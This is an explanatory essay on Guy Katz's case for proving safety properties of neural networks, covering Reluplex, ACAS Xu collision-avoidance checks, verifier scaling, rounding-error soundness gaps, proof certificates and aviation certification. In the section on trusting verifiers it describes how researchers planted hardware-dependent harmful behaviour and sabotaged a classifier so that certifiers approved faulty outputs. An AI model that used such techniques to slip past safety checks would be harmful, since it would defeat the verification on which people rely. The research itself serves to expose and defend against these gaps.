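# Guy Katz's case for provable guarantees in safety-critical AI

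## Who Guy Katz is and why he says testing is not enough

Guy Katz is a professor of computer science at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He works on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs, and applies it to neural networks, the learned programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence. He argues that when human lives depend on a network, tests cannot establish that it is safe, and engineers need proofs covering every permitted input before they can trust or certify it. The argument grew out of work on aircraft, and he has more recently extended it to generative AI.

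Katz earned a master's degree (2012) and a doctorate (2015) under David Harel at the Weizmann Institute of Science, according to the Young Academy of Europe, then was a postdoctoral researcher with Clark Barrett at Stanford University in 2016 and 2017 and joined the Hebrew University in 2018. His funders include Airbus and the defence company Elbit. In 2024 CAV, the main annual conference on computer-aided verification, gave its award to Katz and four co-authors for Reluplex, an algorithm that proves properties of neural networks. His biography in CAV's *Keynotes*, the list of invited talks for the 2026 conference, also mentions the 2026 test-of-time tool award from ETAPS, a group of European software conferences. According to ETAPS's *Rance Cleaveland Test-of-Time Tool Award*, that award went to CVC4/cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver with 111 contributors. It is therefore weak evidence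 about his neural-network tools.

### Networks, properties and proofs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights learned from data instead of rules written by hand. Values pass through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In most of Katz's work that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it is always either on or off. In a summer-school lecture, *Verification of Machine Learning Programs*, Katz (2018) worked through a unit with the weights 1, 2 and −1. The inputs 0, 2 and 3 give 0·1 + 2·2 + 3·(−1) = 1, so the unit outputs 1. The inputs 1, 0 and 3 give −2, so it outputs 0. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a finite set of examples, and its makers then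 expect it to generalise to inputs outside that set.

A property, or specification, is a precise statement of what the outputs must be for a given range of inputs. Katz's standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing. Its neural-network version takes in sensor readings about the aircraft and another aircraft, the intruder, and scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One desirable property is that the network always advises clear of conflict when the intruder is far away.

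Formal verification means proving that a program satisfies such a property, or else finding a counterexample, a concrete input on which the property fails. In the lecture Katz set the task up as a search for trouble. Let *N* be the network, *P* a condition that picks out the inputs of interest, and *Q* a condition that describes bad outputs. The verifier has to settle whether

$$\exists\, x : \; P(x) \wedge Q(N(x))$$

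In the ACAS Xu example, *P* requires a distance reading of at least 40,000, and *Q* holds if any other advisory scores at least as high as "clear of conflict". If no input *x* satisfies both, the property holds across the whole range. Otherwise, the verifier returns such an *x*, which gives the engineers a specific fault to examine.

The same format can describe adversarial inputs, a weakness peculiar to learned programs. These are inputs that somebody has changed too slightly for a person to notice or care, yet the network's answer changes. To rule them out around a given input $x_0$, researchers use *P* to require that each component of *x* is within a small amount δ of the matching component of $x_0$, and *Q* to state that some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. They call this property local robustness. It is convenient because it makes sense for almost any network,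 whereas the ACAS Xu properties had to come from people who understand aircraft.

### The argument in five premises

The 2018 lecture contains the fullest version of Katz's case. He does not number his premises, but they come to five.

1. Networks are opaque, so the familiar ways of checking software by reading it do not apply. Katz's examples in the lecture are code reviews, refactoring and invariants (conditions that a programmer can show to hold at a given point in the code). He repeated the premise two years later in a paper of his own: Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, called it "nearly impossible for humans to reason about the correctness" of such networks.
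2. Tests cover finitely many inputs. The lecture describes certification of ACAS Xu through testing and simulated encounters, and Katz objects that these "only cover a finite set of inputs".
3. Small changes to an input can flip the answer. Katz dates the observation to 2014 and adds that such inputs are usually easy to find, that an attacker can steer the network towards a chosen wrong answer, and that attacks work in the physical world. He imagines somebody altering a stop sign so that a car takes it for a highway entrance. Methods for hardening networks exist, but they usually defend against known attacks, "and then a new attack breaks them".
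4. A proof holds for any possible input, meaning every input that satisfies *P*.
5. Proof costs far more computation than testing, and the price is worth paying, "especially for safety-critical systems (like ACAS Xu)".

Premise 2 is true of every program, and software engineers have always had to work with it. It is a bigger problem for neural networks because of premises 1 and 3. Someone who can read an ordinary program can see where its behaviour changes, and can let one test stand in for a whole class of inputs. Nobody can find those boundaries by reading a network's weights, and adversarial inputs show that a network can be right on a tested input and wrong on one that is almost identical. This reasoning is strongest for image recognition, where a picture has so many pixels that almost all similar pictures go untested. The ACAS Xu network takes only a handful of numbers as input, so testers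 can cover the possible inputs much more densely, though never completely.

Premise 4 is close to true by definition, but the value of a proof depends on the property chosen. A proof that the output is "clear of conflict" at long range does not establish what happens at short range, or whether long range was the right thing to ask about. Katz acknowledges this in the lecture, which lists the need for human input in choosing properties as "a known issue in verification", and he had conceded the same point to an interviewer the year before. Premise 5 is a judgement about value. Katz gives no figures for the cost of a proof or the harm it might avert, so the lecture does not settle the matter for a reader who doubts the premise.

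### From a black box in 2017 to regulators in 2026

Katz, Barrett and three colleagues (2017) first made the argument in print in *Reluplex*. They described the difficulty of giving formal guarantees as "a major obstacle" to using networks in safety-critical systems, and wrote that manual reasoning about large networks is impossible. In July of that year Katz explained the work to a general audience in the Weizmann Institute of Science's *The Human Test for Computer-Written Code* (2017), for which the institute interviewed him as a former student about to join the Hebrew University. He described a network as a black box made of switches and said that 300 switches have 2³⁰⁰ possible settings. He and his Stanford colleagues had found a way to discard settings that cannot occur, which left around a million for a computer to check. He reported that "all properties being tested held, except for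 one, which was later fixed". He also mentioned a project with Intel on autonomous cars, several scales larger than the aircraft work, and said that finding out from engineers which properties to check "still requires human input".

The Intel collaboration produced a short progress report the following January, *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Julian and colleagues, 2018). Katz and his co-authors gave autonomous driving and flight control as the reasons for wanting proofs and admitted that existing methods could handle only small systems. They proposed building faster verifiers and finding ways to design networks that are easier to verify.

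In the July 2018 lecture, Katz shifted his emphasis to certification, a regulator's formal acceptance that a product meets its safety requirements. An earlier design for ACAS Xu stored its advice in a 2-gigabyte lookup table. The developers replaced the table with neural networks of 3 megabytes, and Katz pointed out that the switch "requires a new certification procedure", since nobody had an established way to approve a network for this job. He noted that testing covers a finite set of cases and claimed only that "verification can help".

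By 2023 he was writing much more forcefully. The European Research Council (ERC) funded his project VeriDeL in that year's round, and CORDIS, the EU's research database, reproduces the project's objective, written in the first person, under the title *Optimising the transparency and precision of deep neural networks' decision-making*. Katz wrote there of deep neural networks that "we do not understand their decision making and cannot prove their correctness", and that the outcome could be devastating. He promised techniques for networks orders of magnitude larger than verifiers could then handle.

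Katz addressed generative AI in 2025, after the Hebrew University joined RobustifAI, a three-year European consortium of 18 partners with a budget of €9.3 million. He leads the university's part. In the university's announcement, *Hebrew University Joins RobustifAI*, Steigman (2025) quotes him as saying that "we must ensure it operates safely, reliably, and ethically", above all where human lives and physical systems are involved. He doesn't mention proof in the quotation, and the project's aims are broader than his usual ones, since its description on CORDIS covers technical, operational and user robustness. A press quotation is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, but someone with no interest in formal verification could have made the same statement.

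Katz returns to proof in his CAV keynote on 29 July 2026, but according to the abstract in CAV's programme, the subject is now formal explanations, which prove that certain features of an input were enough to determine the network's answer. Katz offers them to "high-stakes stakeholders and regulators" as something firmer than today's heuristic explanation tools. His biography now lists large language models among the systems he works on.

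Throughout the nine years, Katz has described neural networks as black boxes and acknowledged that the methods struggle with large ones. He first wanted to prove how a network behaves over a range of inputs, and later also why it gave a particular answer. The systems he discusses have grown from a compact controller with 300 switches in 2017 to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI, by 2025.

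Katz takes nearly all his detailed examples from aviation. He refers to ACAS Xu throughout the lecture, the Weizmann interview is about the FAA program, and the one concrete failure in the grant text is a network that gives an aircraft a wrong turning advisory. He mentions cars often but briefly, as the Intel project, the stop sign, or an item in a list beside unmanned aircraft. He has said almost nothing about medicine. The lecture mentions hospitals once, in a list of places that run on software, and the grant text lists "medical" between "financial" and "transportation". The longer mentions were written by others. The unsigned summary of VeriDeL on CORDIS includes a requirement that healthcare decision-support tools behave consistently and fairly in unusual circumstances. Yissum, the Hebrew University's technology-transfer company, lists healthcare as a market for his group's methods but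 uses a self-driving car as its example. None of these texts specifies a medical property that a verifier could check, so the case for medicine rests on analogy with aircraft.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Katz makes two claims, one much weaker than the other. The weaker claim is that a proof, where engineers can get one, gives more assurance about the stated property than any set of tests. The five premises support this claim well, and it is hard to see how anyone could reject it for a correct proof of a well-chosen property.

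Katz makes his strong claim in the grant text, where he wrote that the lack of formal guarantees "is preventing their safe deployment in critical systems". He opens the same text by saying that engineers already use neural networks in critical financial, medical and transportation systems, so he must mean that companies deploy the networks but nobody is yet entitled to call the result safe. That is a claim about how much evidence safety requires, and his premises do not establish it. If tests leave some inputs unchecked, some risk remains unexamined, but whether that risk is too large to accept depends on how often those inputs occur and what happens when they do.

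Katz concedes in his text on CORDIS that verification "currently only scales to medium-sized" networks and that real-world systems are much larger. If safe deployment required proof, as the strong claim holds, hardly any large network in a critical system could have counted as safe in 2023, however long and well it had performed. Some readers will accept that conclusion, while others will see it as a reason to doubt the strong claim.

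The wording is looser elsewhere. Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the unexpected behaviour of networks would probably either lead to unsafe systems or restrict their use. According to the VeriDeL summary on CORDIS, lack of transparency "limits the use of AI" where it could do most good, and the project's tools are meant to make systems "easier to certify". The difference may be partly because a grant application has to convince a panel that its problem is urgent.

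Katz's 2020 paper is the best evidence that he has not always held the strong claim. In it he wrote that formal methods for networks had limited scalability and do not show an engineer how to correct a fault once it is found. He proposed surrounding the network with override rules, short pieces of hand-written code that replace its decision in specified circumstances. One of his examples was DeepRM, a network that assigns computing resources to waiting jobs and sometimes tries to assign them to a job that does not exist. An override rule detects the mistake and makes the system pass instead. Katz wrote of an urgent need to ensure the safety of systems that contain networks, "specifically by using override rules", and he treated the network as a black box, with rules that did not depend on its internal workings.

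Proof still has a role in that design, but a smaller one. Suppose one rule forces a certain action whenever the inputs meet some condition, and another engineer later adds a rule that forbids the same action after three repetitions. If the system receives the same qualifying input often enough, the two rules together block every available action and the system stops. Katz recommended running a verifier after adding each rule to catch such conflicts. In this case, the verifier examines the hand-written code around the network, which people can read.

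## How a proof covers the inputs that tests miss

A verifier answers one question: for every input *x* that satisfies *P*, does the output *N(x)* satisfy *Q*?

$$\forall\, x : \; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(N(x))$$

This reverses the question from Katz's lecture, so *Q* describes acceptable outputs instead of bad ones. The verifier still searches for a counterexample, and it proves the property only if it shows that none exists. If the search stops before finding a counterexample or ruling one out, the result is inconclusive.

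### A fault between the tests

Take a network with one input between 0 and 1, three ReLUs and the output

$$y = 100\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.54) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.55) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.56)]$$

The property is that *y* never exceeds 0.5. An engineer who tests the inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets *y* = 0 every time, so the network passes. But the output climbs from 0 at *x* = 0.54 to 1 at *x* = 0.55 and drops back to 0 at *x* = 0.56. It exceeds the limit everywhere between 0.545 and 0.555, which is 1% of the inputs. Random tests do somewhat better. Each has a 99% chance of missing the fault, so the chance that a hundred of them all miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Tests spaced 0.01 apart would land exactly on 0.55, but the engineer would already have to know the spike's width to know that this spacing was fine enough.

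Every ReLU is either on or off, and once a verifier fixes which ones are on, the whole network becomes a linear formula. Three ReLUs have eight on/off patterns, but only four can occur here. For instance, if the second ReLU is on, *x* is above 0.55, so the first must be on too.

| ReLUs that are on | Inputs | Output | Can *y* exceed 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.54 | 0 | No |
| First | 0.54 to 0.55 | 100*x* − 54 | Yes, above *x* = 0.545 |
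| First and second | 0.55 to 0.56 | 56 − 100*x* | Yes, below *x* = 0.555 |
| All three | 0.56 to 1 | 0 | No |

Each row is a small linear problem, and the second yields a counterexample such as *x* = 0.55. If the engineers then change the limit to 1, the same four calculations prove the new property, because the four rows cover every input from 0 to 1 and none contains a violation of *y* ≤ 1.

### How Reluplex avoids most of the patterns

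Checking every pattern is feasible with three ReLUs but not with 300, so Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex so that it would rarely have to check them all. The name is short for "ReLU with Simplex", and simplex is a standard algorithm for linear problems. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable, along with a lower and an upper bound. The values always satisfy the equations but may fall outside their bounds, so the algorithm repeatedly picks an out-of-bounds variable and moves it back, adjusting others to match. It stops when every variable is within its bounds, which gives a solution, or when one can't be brought within them, which means no solution exists.

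Simplex cannot express a ReLU, so Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relationship.

1. It runs the linear solver on the network's weights, the condition *P* and the violation of *Q*, ignoring the link between each ReLU's two variables.
2. It repairs any ReLU whose two values do not match by changing one of them. If the repair pushes another variable out of bounds, the linear solver fixes that in turn.
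3. Along the way it uses the equations to tighten the bounds. When the lower bound on a ReLU's incoming value rises above zero, that ReLU must be on, and when the upper bound falls below zero it must be off.
4. It splits the problem only when a ReLU keeps breaking (after five repairs, in the experiments). It then examines the "on" case and the "off" case separately. When a case ends in a contradiction, Reluplex backs out of it, sometimes undoing several splits at once.

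The paper traces Reluplex on a network with two ReLUs as it searches for an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5. All values start at zero. The linear solver raises the output to 0.5, which forces the first ReLU's outgoing value up to 0.5 while its incoming value is still 0. A repair raises the incoming value to 0.5, and the equations then force the network's input to 0.5 too. This input satisfies all the constraints, and Reluplex finds it without splitting any ReLU into cases.

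In the spike network, bound tightening saves Reluplex from checking the four impossible on/off patterns. Suppose Reluplex splits on the second ReLU. If that ReLU is on, *x* is at least 0.55, so the first ReLU receives at least 0.01 and must also be on. If it is off, *x* is at most 0.55, so the third receives at most −0.01 and must also be off. Each case leaves one ReLU undecided.

Katz and colleagues proved that the method is sound and complete. A sound verifier never reports that a false property has been proved, and a complete one always reaches an answer, given enough time. Both proofs assume exact arithmetic.

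### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

The ACAS Xu developers turned to neural networks because they doubted that the original lookup table would fit on certified aircraft hardware. A network also interpolates smoothly between the table's entries, and sometimes performed better than the table. To make lookups faster, the developers split the network into 45, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and 300 ReLUs in six layers. Katz and colleagues considered the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour in a network.

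They checked ten properties. One was that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks it applied to in just under eight hours, or about 11 minutes each. Another property requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. They had to define "near" numerically, as between 250 and 400 feet, and the proof for one network took more than five hours. The slowest proof for a single network took 50 hours.

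The property that failed covers the case where an intruder is at a very different altitude and the previous advisory was "weak left". The network should then either continue with that advisory or declare the aircraft clear of conflict. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input on which the network does neither, contradicting the lookup table. The authors wrote that retraining would fix this. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, but they could not have proved, as Reluplex did for other properties, that no bad input exists.

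The paper's results are more mixed than Katz's summary for the Weizmann Institute of Science, in which he said that every property held except one. A second property, that "clear of conflict" should never receive the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, failed on 35 of the 36 networks it applied to. Katz and his co-authors accept this failure because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Reluplex also ran out of time checking a third property, and checking a fourth on four of the 45 networks.

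The saving in work was still enormous, and the paper's counts are consistent with the institute's figure of about a million patterns out of 2³⁰⁰. Each property took between about 24,000 and 1.5 million splits in total, and splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest. Existing tools could not do this. In a test of eight simpler queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all of them, each within 93 seconds, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three and the logic solver CVC4 solved none.

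### Scale

A network with 300 ReLUs is tiny, and sceptics can point to the Reluplex paper's own proof that the verification problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed answer is quick to check (here, by running the network on the proposed counterexample), but a fast method for finding answers would also give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are quick to check. The proof builds logical operations out of ReLUs. For example, if *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it acts as a logical "or". Enough of these pieces can turn any 3-SAT problem, a famously hard type of puzzle, into a question about a network.

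Unless all such problems turn out to have fast solutions, which few computer scientists expect, every complete verifier will therefore be extremely slow on some networks, and better engineering cannot change that. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the network in a particular aircraft is one of the slow ones, or that size alone determines the difficulty. The ACAS Xu networks are all the same size, yet Reluplex needed minutes for a property that covered a thin slice of encounters and never finished one that covered almost every possible encounter. A narrow *P* fixes most ReLUs as either on or off, which leaves fewer cases to check.

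Researchers measure what verifiers can handle in practice at a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The networks range from about 100 parameters (weights and similar numbers) to 138 million. The ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 parameters each, are now among the small ones. The organisers allowed 116 seconds per query on these, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days. The winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN also splits on ReLUs, but it relies mainly on fast bound calculations on graphics processors. Marabou, which Katz and his collaborators developed as the successor to Reluplex, is not among the seven tools.

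The network with 138 million parameters is VGG-16, an image classifier whose queries start with changes to a single pixel. Four of the seven tools attempted it. A tool that runs out of time on a query scores nothing, so a network can be on the problem list even if no one has solved all its queries. Newer designs are harder to verify. The vision transformer set, for example, has two networks that its proposers deliberately made shallow and narrow. Each has fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60% of images correctly. The largest networks that researchers try to verify have grown about ten-thousandfold since 2017, but the questions about large networks are usually much narrower than "what does this aircraft do whenever an intruder is ahead?"

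Recent improvements to the search itself help, but they are too modest to extend verification from medium-sized networks to large ones. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, which Katz co-wrote, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster by having it record combinations of on and off that had led to contradictions and skip them in later, related queries. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut average times by 17% to 30% on 500 image problems by skipping steps in the search.

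Katz has also pursued abstraction, which could in principle save far more work. The verifier replaces the network with a simpler one whose outputs are guaranteed to include all of the original's, and then checks the simpler one. In the spike network, dropping the second ReLU leaves 100[ReLU(*x* − 0.54) + ReLU(*x* − 0.56)], which is never smaller than the original output. For inputs up to 0.545, this formula stays at or below 0.5, which proves the property there with one ReLU fewer. Over the whole range it reaches 90, which neither proves nor disproves the property for the original, so the verifier has to restore the missing ReLU and try again. Abstraction helps when the simpler network is enough to settle the question, and nobody can be sure of that in advance.

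### Trusting the verifier

A proof also depends on the program that produced it. Reluplex rounded numbers to a limited number of digits, as computers usually do, because exact fractions would have made it at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues had it measure the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuild its equations if the error passed one millionth, but they acknowledged that this "does not guarantee soundness". The ACAS Xu results are therefore very strong evidence but, strictly speaking, not quite proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such rounding errors to find inputs that refuted robustness claims made by a complete verifier.

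Exact arithmetic inside the verifier would not solve the whole problem, because the network itself runs on a computer that rounds. Even the order of additions can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 when the computer works from left to right, and to 1 when it subtracts the large numbers first. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such differences to plant harmful behaviour that appears only on some hardware or software, and every verifier they tested failed to detect some of it.

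How much this matters depends on who made the network, as Murray (2026) measured in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray attacked a certifier that computes how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes, and approves an image if the winning score is too far ahead for any permitted change to overturn it. The certifier has been formally proved correct and works in exact fractions, so any false approval had to come from rounding in the network. On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray's search found no false approvals of test images at the usual sizes of change. It did find some for changes of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter.

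Murray then sabotaged the classifier for handwritten digits by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. This makes almost no difference in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave fewer digits for the original values. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted change that altered the answer. The same change to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false approvals, or 2.5% and 7.9%. The true numbers may be higher because the search was not exhaustive.

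So rounding looks like a minor risk for an aircraft maker that trains its own networks in good faith. A regulator has more reason to worry about a network from a supplier it does not trust. Murray also built a certifier that calculates the worst possible rounding error and requires the winning score to be ahead by that much more. It rejected every false approval the search found, and on most of the networks it rejected few of the genuine ones.

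Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. The VNN-COMP organisers award 10 points for a right answer and subtract 150 for a wrong one. One of their problem sets consists entirely of false properties with well-hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug. This problem set is still a test, so it can miss bugs that its problems don't trigger.

Katz's answer is the proof certificate, a record of the verifier's reasoning that a separate and much simpler program can check. A counterexample needs no certificate, because anyone can check it by running the network on it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that the certificate for a proof is a tree that repeats the verifier's splits, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. In the proof that the spike network obeys *y* ≤ 1, for example, one branch covers the case where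 only the first ReLU is on. A violation there would need *x* ≤ 0.55, *y* = 100*x* − 54 and *y* > 1 all at once. Multiplying the first condition by 100 gives 100*x* ≤ 55, so *y* is at most 1, which contradicts the third. The multipliers are 100, 1 and 1, and the checker only has to do the sum, regardless of how the verifier found them.

Marabou can produce these certificates, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), which Katz also worked on, reports that they take up a lot of memory and that the verifier has to switch off some of its shortcuts to write them. Before this paper, no certificate-producing tool could use abstraction. The paper proposes a certificate in two parts, one proving the property for the simplified network and the other proving that the simplified network covers the original. The authors describe this approach as work in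 progress.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), another paper Katz co-authored, points out that certificates move the need for trust to the checker. The original checker was part of Marabou and used rounded arithmetic, which raised the same doubts again. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), those doubts led researchers to build the first checker that is itself formally verified. A bug in Marabou can still waste time, but it should no longer lead the checker to accept a false proof.

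A perfect checker would still approve Murray's sabotaged network, because the certificate describes the network in exact arithmetic and the fault exists only in the rounded version. It also wouldn't catch a mistake in copying the weights into the verifier or in specifying the property to prove. Engineers who want a proof about the system that flies also need a bound on rounding like Murray's, and they need to know exactly which hardware and software will run the network.

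## Whether certification needs proof or a measured failure rate

Two sets of guidelines govern the software on an airliner. DO-178 covers how engineers write and test the code, and ARP-4754 covers the aircraft's systems as a whole, including how often each may fail. Neither requires a mathematical proof, and neither fits neural networks well.

DO-178 sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could kill people, down to E. Engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement, test it against that requirement and measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the program. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that tests of the most critical software must produce every possible outcome of each decision in the program and of each condition within a decision. For example, if an alarm sounds when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its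 landing gear up, the tests must make the alarm both sound and stay silent, and make each of the two conditions both true and false.

Engineers learn almost nothing about a network from this coverage measure. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage because every neuron takes some part in every calculation. Engineers also can't trace an individual weight to a requirement. Goodloe, of NASA, sees a deeper problem in that there may be no precise requirement to test against. For example, developers can collect gigabytes of bird pictures but can't write down what makes one of the birds a hummingbird.

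Under ARP-4754, safety engineers assess the consequences of each system's failure and set the maximum permitted probability accordingly. For large airliners, the limits are about one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure, one in ten million for a hazardous one and one in 100,000 for a major one. These correspond to software levels A, B and C. But engineers don't normally calculate a failure probability for conventional software. They rely instead on the processes DO-178 requires, which get stricter from level C to level A.

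That approach has worked very well. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178. This is true only if the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 count as failures of design rather than software. The flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor, as its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would have succeeded.

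### Three billion hours

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers need that chance to be at most 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network restarts the count, because the new version may have new faults.

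This is a better argument for Katz's position than his usual one, that tests cover finitely many inputs, because it quantifies how much the tests leave unknown. But it weakens quickly as the permitted failure rate rises. For a major failure, the same formula gives 300,000 hours, which 100 such aircraft would fly in a year. Measurement is therefore impractical at level A, very slow at level B and feasible at level C.

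The arithmetic also doesn't show that proof can fill the gap. A proof about a network doesn't cover broken sensors or any property that nobody thought to state. Engineers can also split the requirement between two systems. If a network fails once in 100,000 hours, and an independent backup misses one in 10,000 of those failures, the pair fails once in a billion hours, and engineers can measure both rates. But independence is hard to ensure, because the same fog might make both systems fail.

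Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a flight demonstration of this kind of design. A network planned how to avoid another aircraft, conventional software produced a backup plan, and a third program predicted where each plan would lead and chose between them. The engineers also tested the system with a deliberately defective network.

### What regulators accept now

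Neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the American regulator requires proofs about neural networks, and EASA does not yet accept networks in the functions where the arithmetic gives the strongest reason for proofs. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA tells developers to check robustness with test cases. It calls formal methods "promising" for this purpose, though so far limited to "local evaluations", and also suggests using them to find adversarial inputs for retraining.

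EASA comes closest to requiring formal methods on a narrower question, whether a network behaves the same after engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. It expects "specific verification methods" to be necessary and gives formal methods as an example, but it also mentions running the same test data through both versions, so it permits formal methods without requiring them. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no learned component at level A or B.

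EASA is still developing its rules for AI. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a further draft of the concept paper, covering reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, and took comments until August. That September, EASA (2026) summarised its approach for Asian and Pacific regulators, listing robustness testing and performance monitoring but not mentioning formal methods. Developers who want to rely on formal methods have little guidance because, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out, regulators have not said which tools and methods would meet EASA's objectives.

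The FAA, the American regulator, works case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, describe a small network from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot can ignore it, so it is rated level D. The FAA agreed on what evidence would be acceptable after Collins described the network's design, training data and test results. The FAA generally wants developers to set requirements for a network's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes, then show that the deployed system meets them. A proof could help with sensitivity, but the FAA's requirements mostly call for measurement.

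The two regulators may eventually share a standard, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing the standard, describes a draft that goes only up to level C and covers only networks that do not learn in service. The committee calls its approach "performance-based" and equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. The presentation does not mention formal methods. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave the end of 2026.

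Formal methods have more support among engineers who would have to use them. Cofer argued in 2023 that networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, such as ACAS Xu, could qualify even for level A, provided developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour. He listed formal methods as one way to do so, alongside ordinary mathematical reasoning and extremely dense testing. Cofer and his colleagues had already used Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance.

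A counterexample matters to a regulator only if it could occur in flight. Developers often give a verifier a separate range for each input. Liu argues in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that this includes many impossible combinations, because sensor readings depend on one another. He proposes restricting the search to the smallest convex region that contains the recorded data. This removes many irrelevant counterexamples, but the proof then covers only that region, and someone has to show that the aircraft's sensor readings will stay inside it.

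### The case for measuring

Regulators already accept a small chance of catastrophe, such as one in a billion, so estimating that chance addresses their question more directly than looking for a single bad input. Levy and Perl compare this to speed limits, which society sets knowing that some drivers who obey them will crash. They want regulators to publicly set an acceptable failure rate and developers to show by sampling that they meet it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. In medicine, the software standard IEC 62304 relies on inspecting code, as DO-178 does, so it has the same problem with neural networks.

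Sampling only requires running the network, so it works on very large networks and on those whose weights are secret. It can also be far quicker than test flights. If 4.6 billion random inputs produce no failure, then with 99% confidence the network fails on fewer than one in a billion such inputs. At 10,000 inputs a second, the test takes a little over five days. Converting the result into a failure rate per flight hour is harder, because a system that decides once a second makes 3,600 decisions an hour, and the inputs in real flights may not resemble the random ones.

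Field data avoid the second problem because the inputs are real. They also test the sensors, the hardware's rounding, the people who respond to the output and the designers' choice of what to check, all of which are only assumed in a proof about the network. Field data are also available where Goodloe's missing specification makes a proof impossible, since people can count injured pedestrians without defining a pedestrian in pixels.

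### RoMA and DEM

Katz and his co-authors have worked on statistical methods for years. The European grant in which he made his strong claim helped fund some of this work. RoMA, which Natan Levy and Katz introduced in 2021, estimates how often random disturbances, such as scratches on a camera lens, would change a network's answer to a given input.

1. It generates many random variations of the input, all within a set distance.
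2. It runs the network on each and records the score of the leading wrong answer.
3. It checks whether those scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them and checks again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score above a chosen threshold.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs in one category, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

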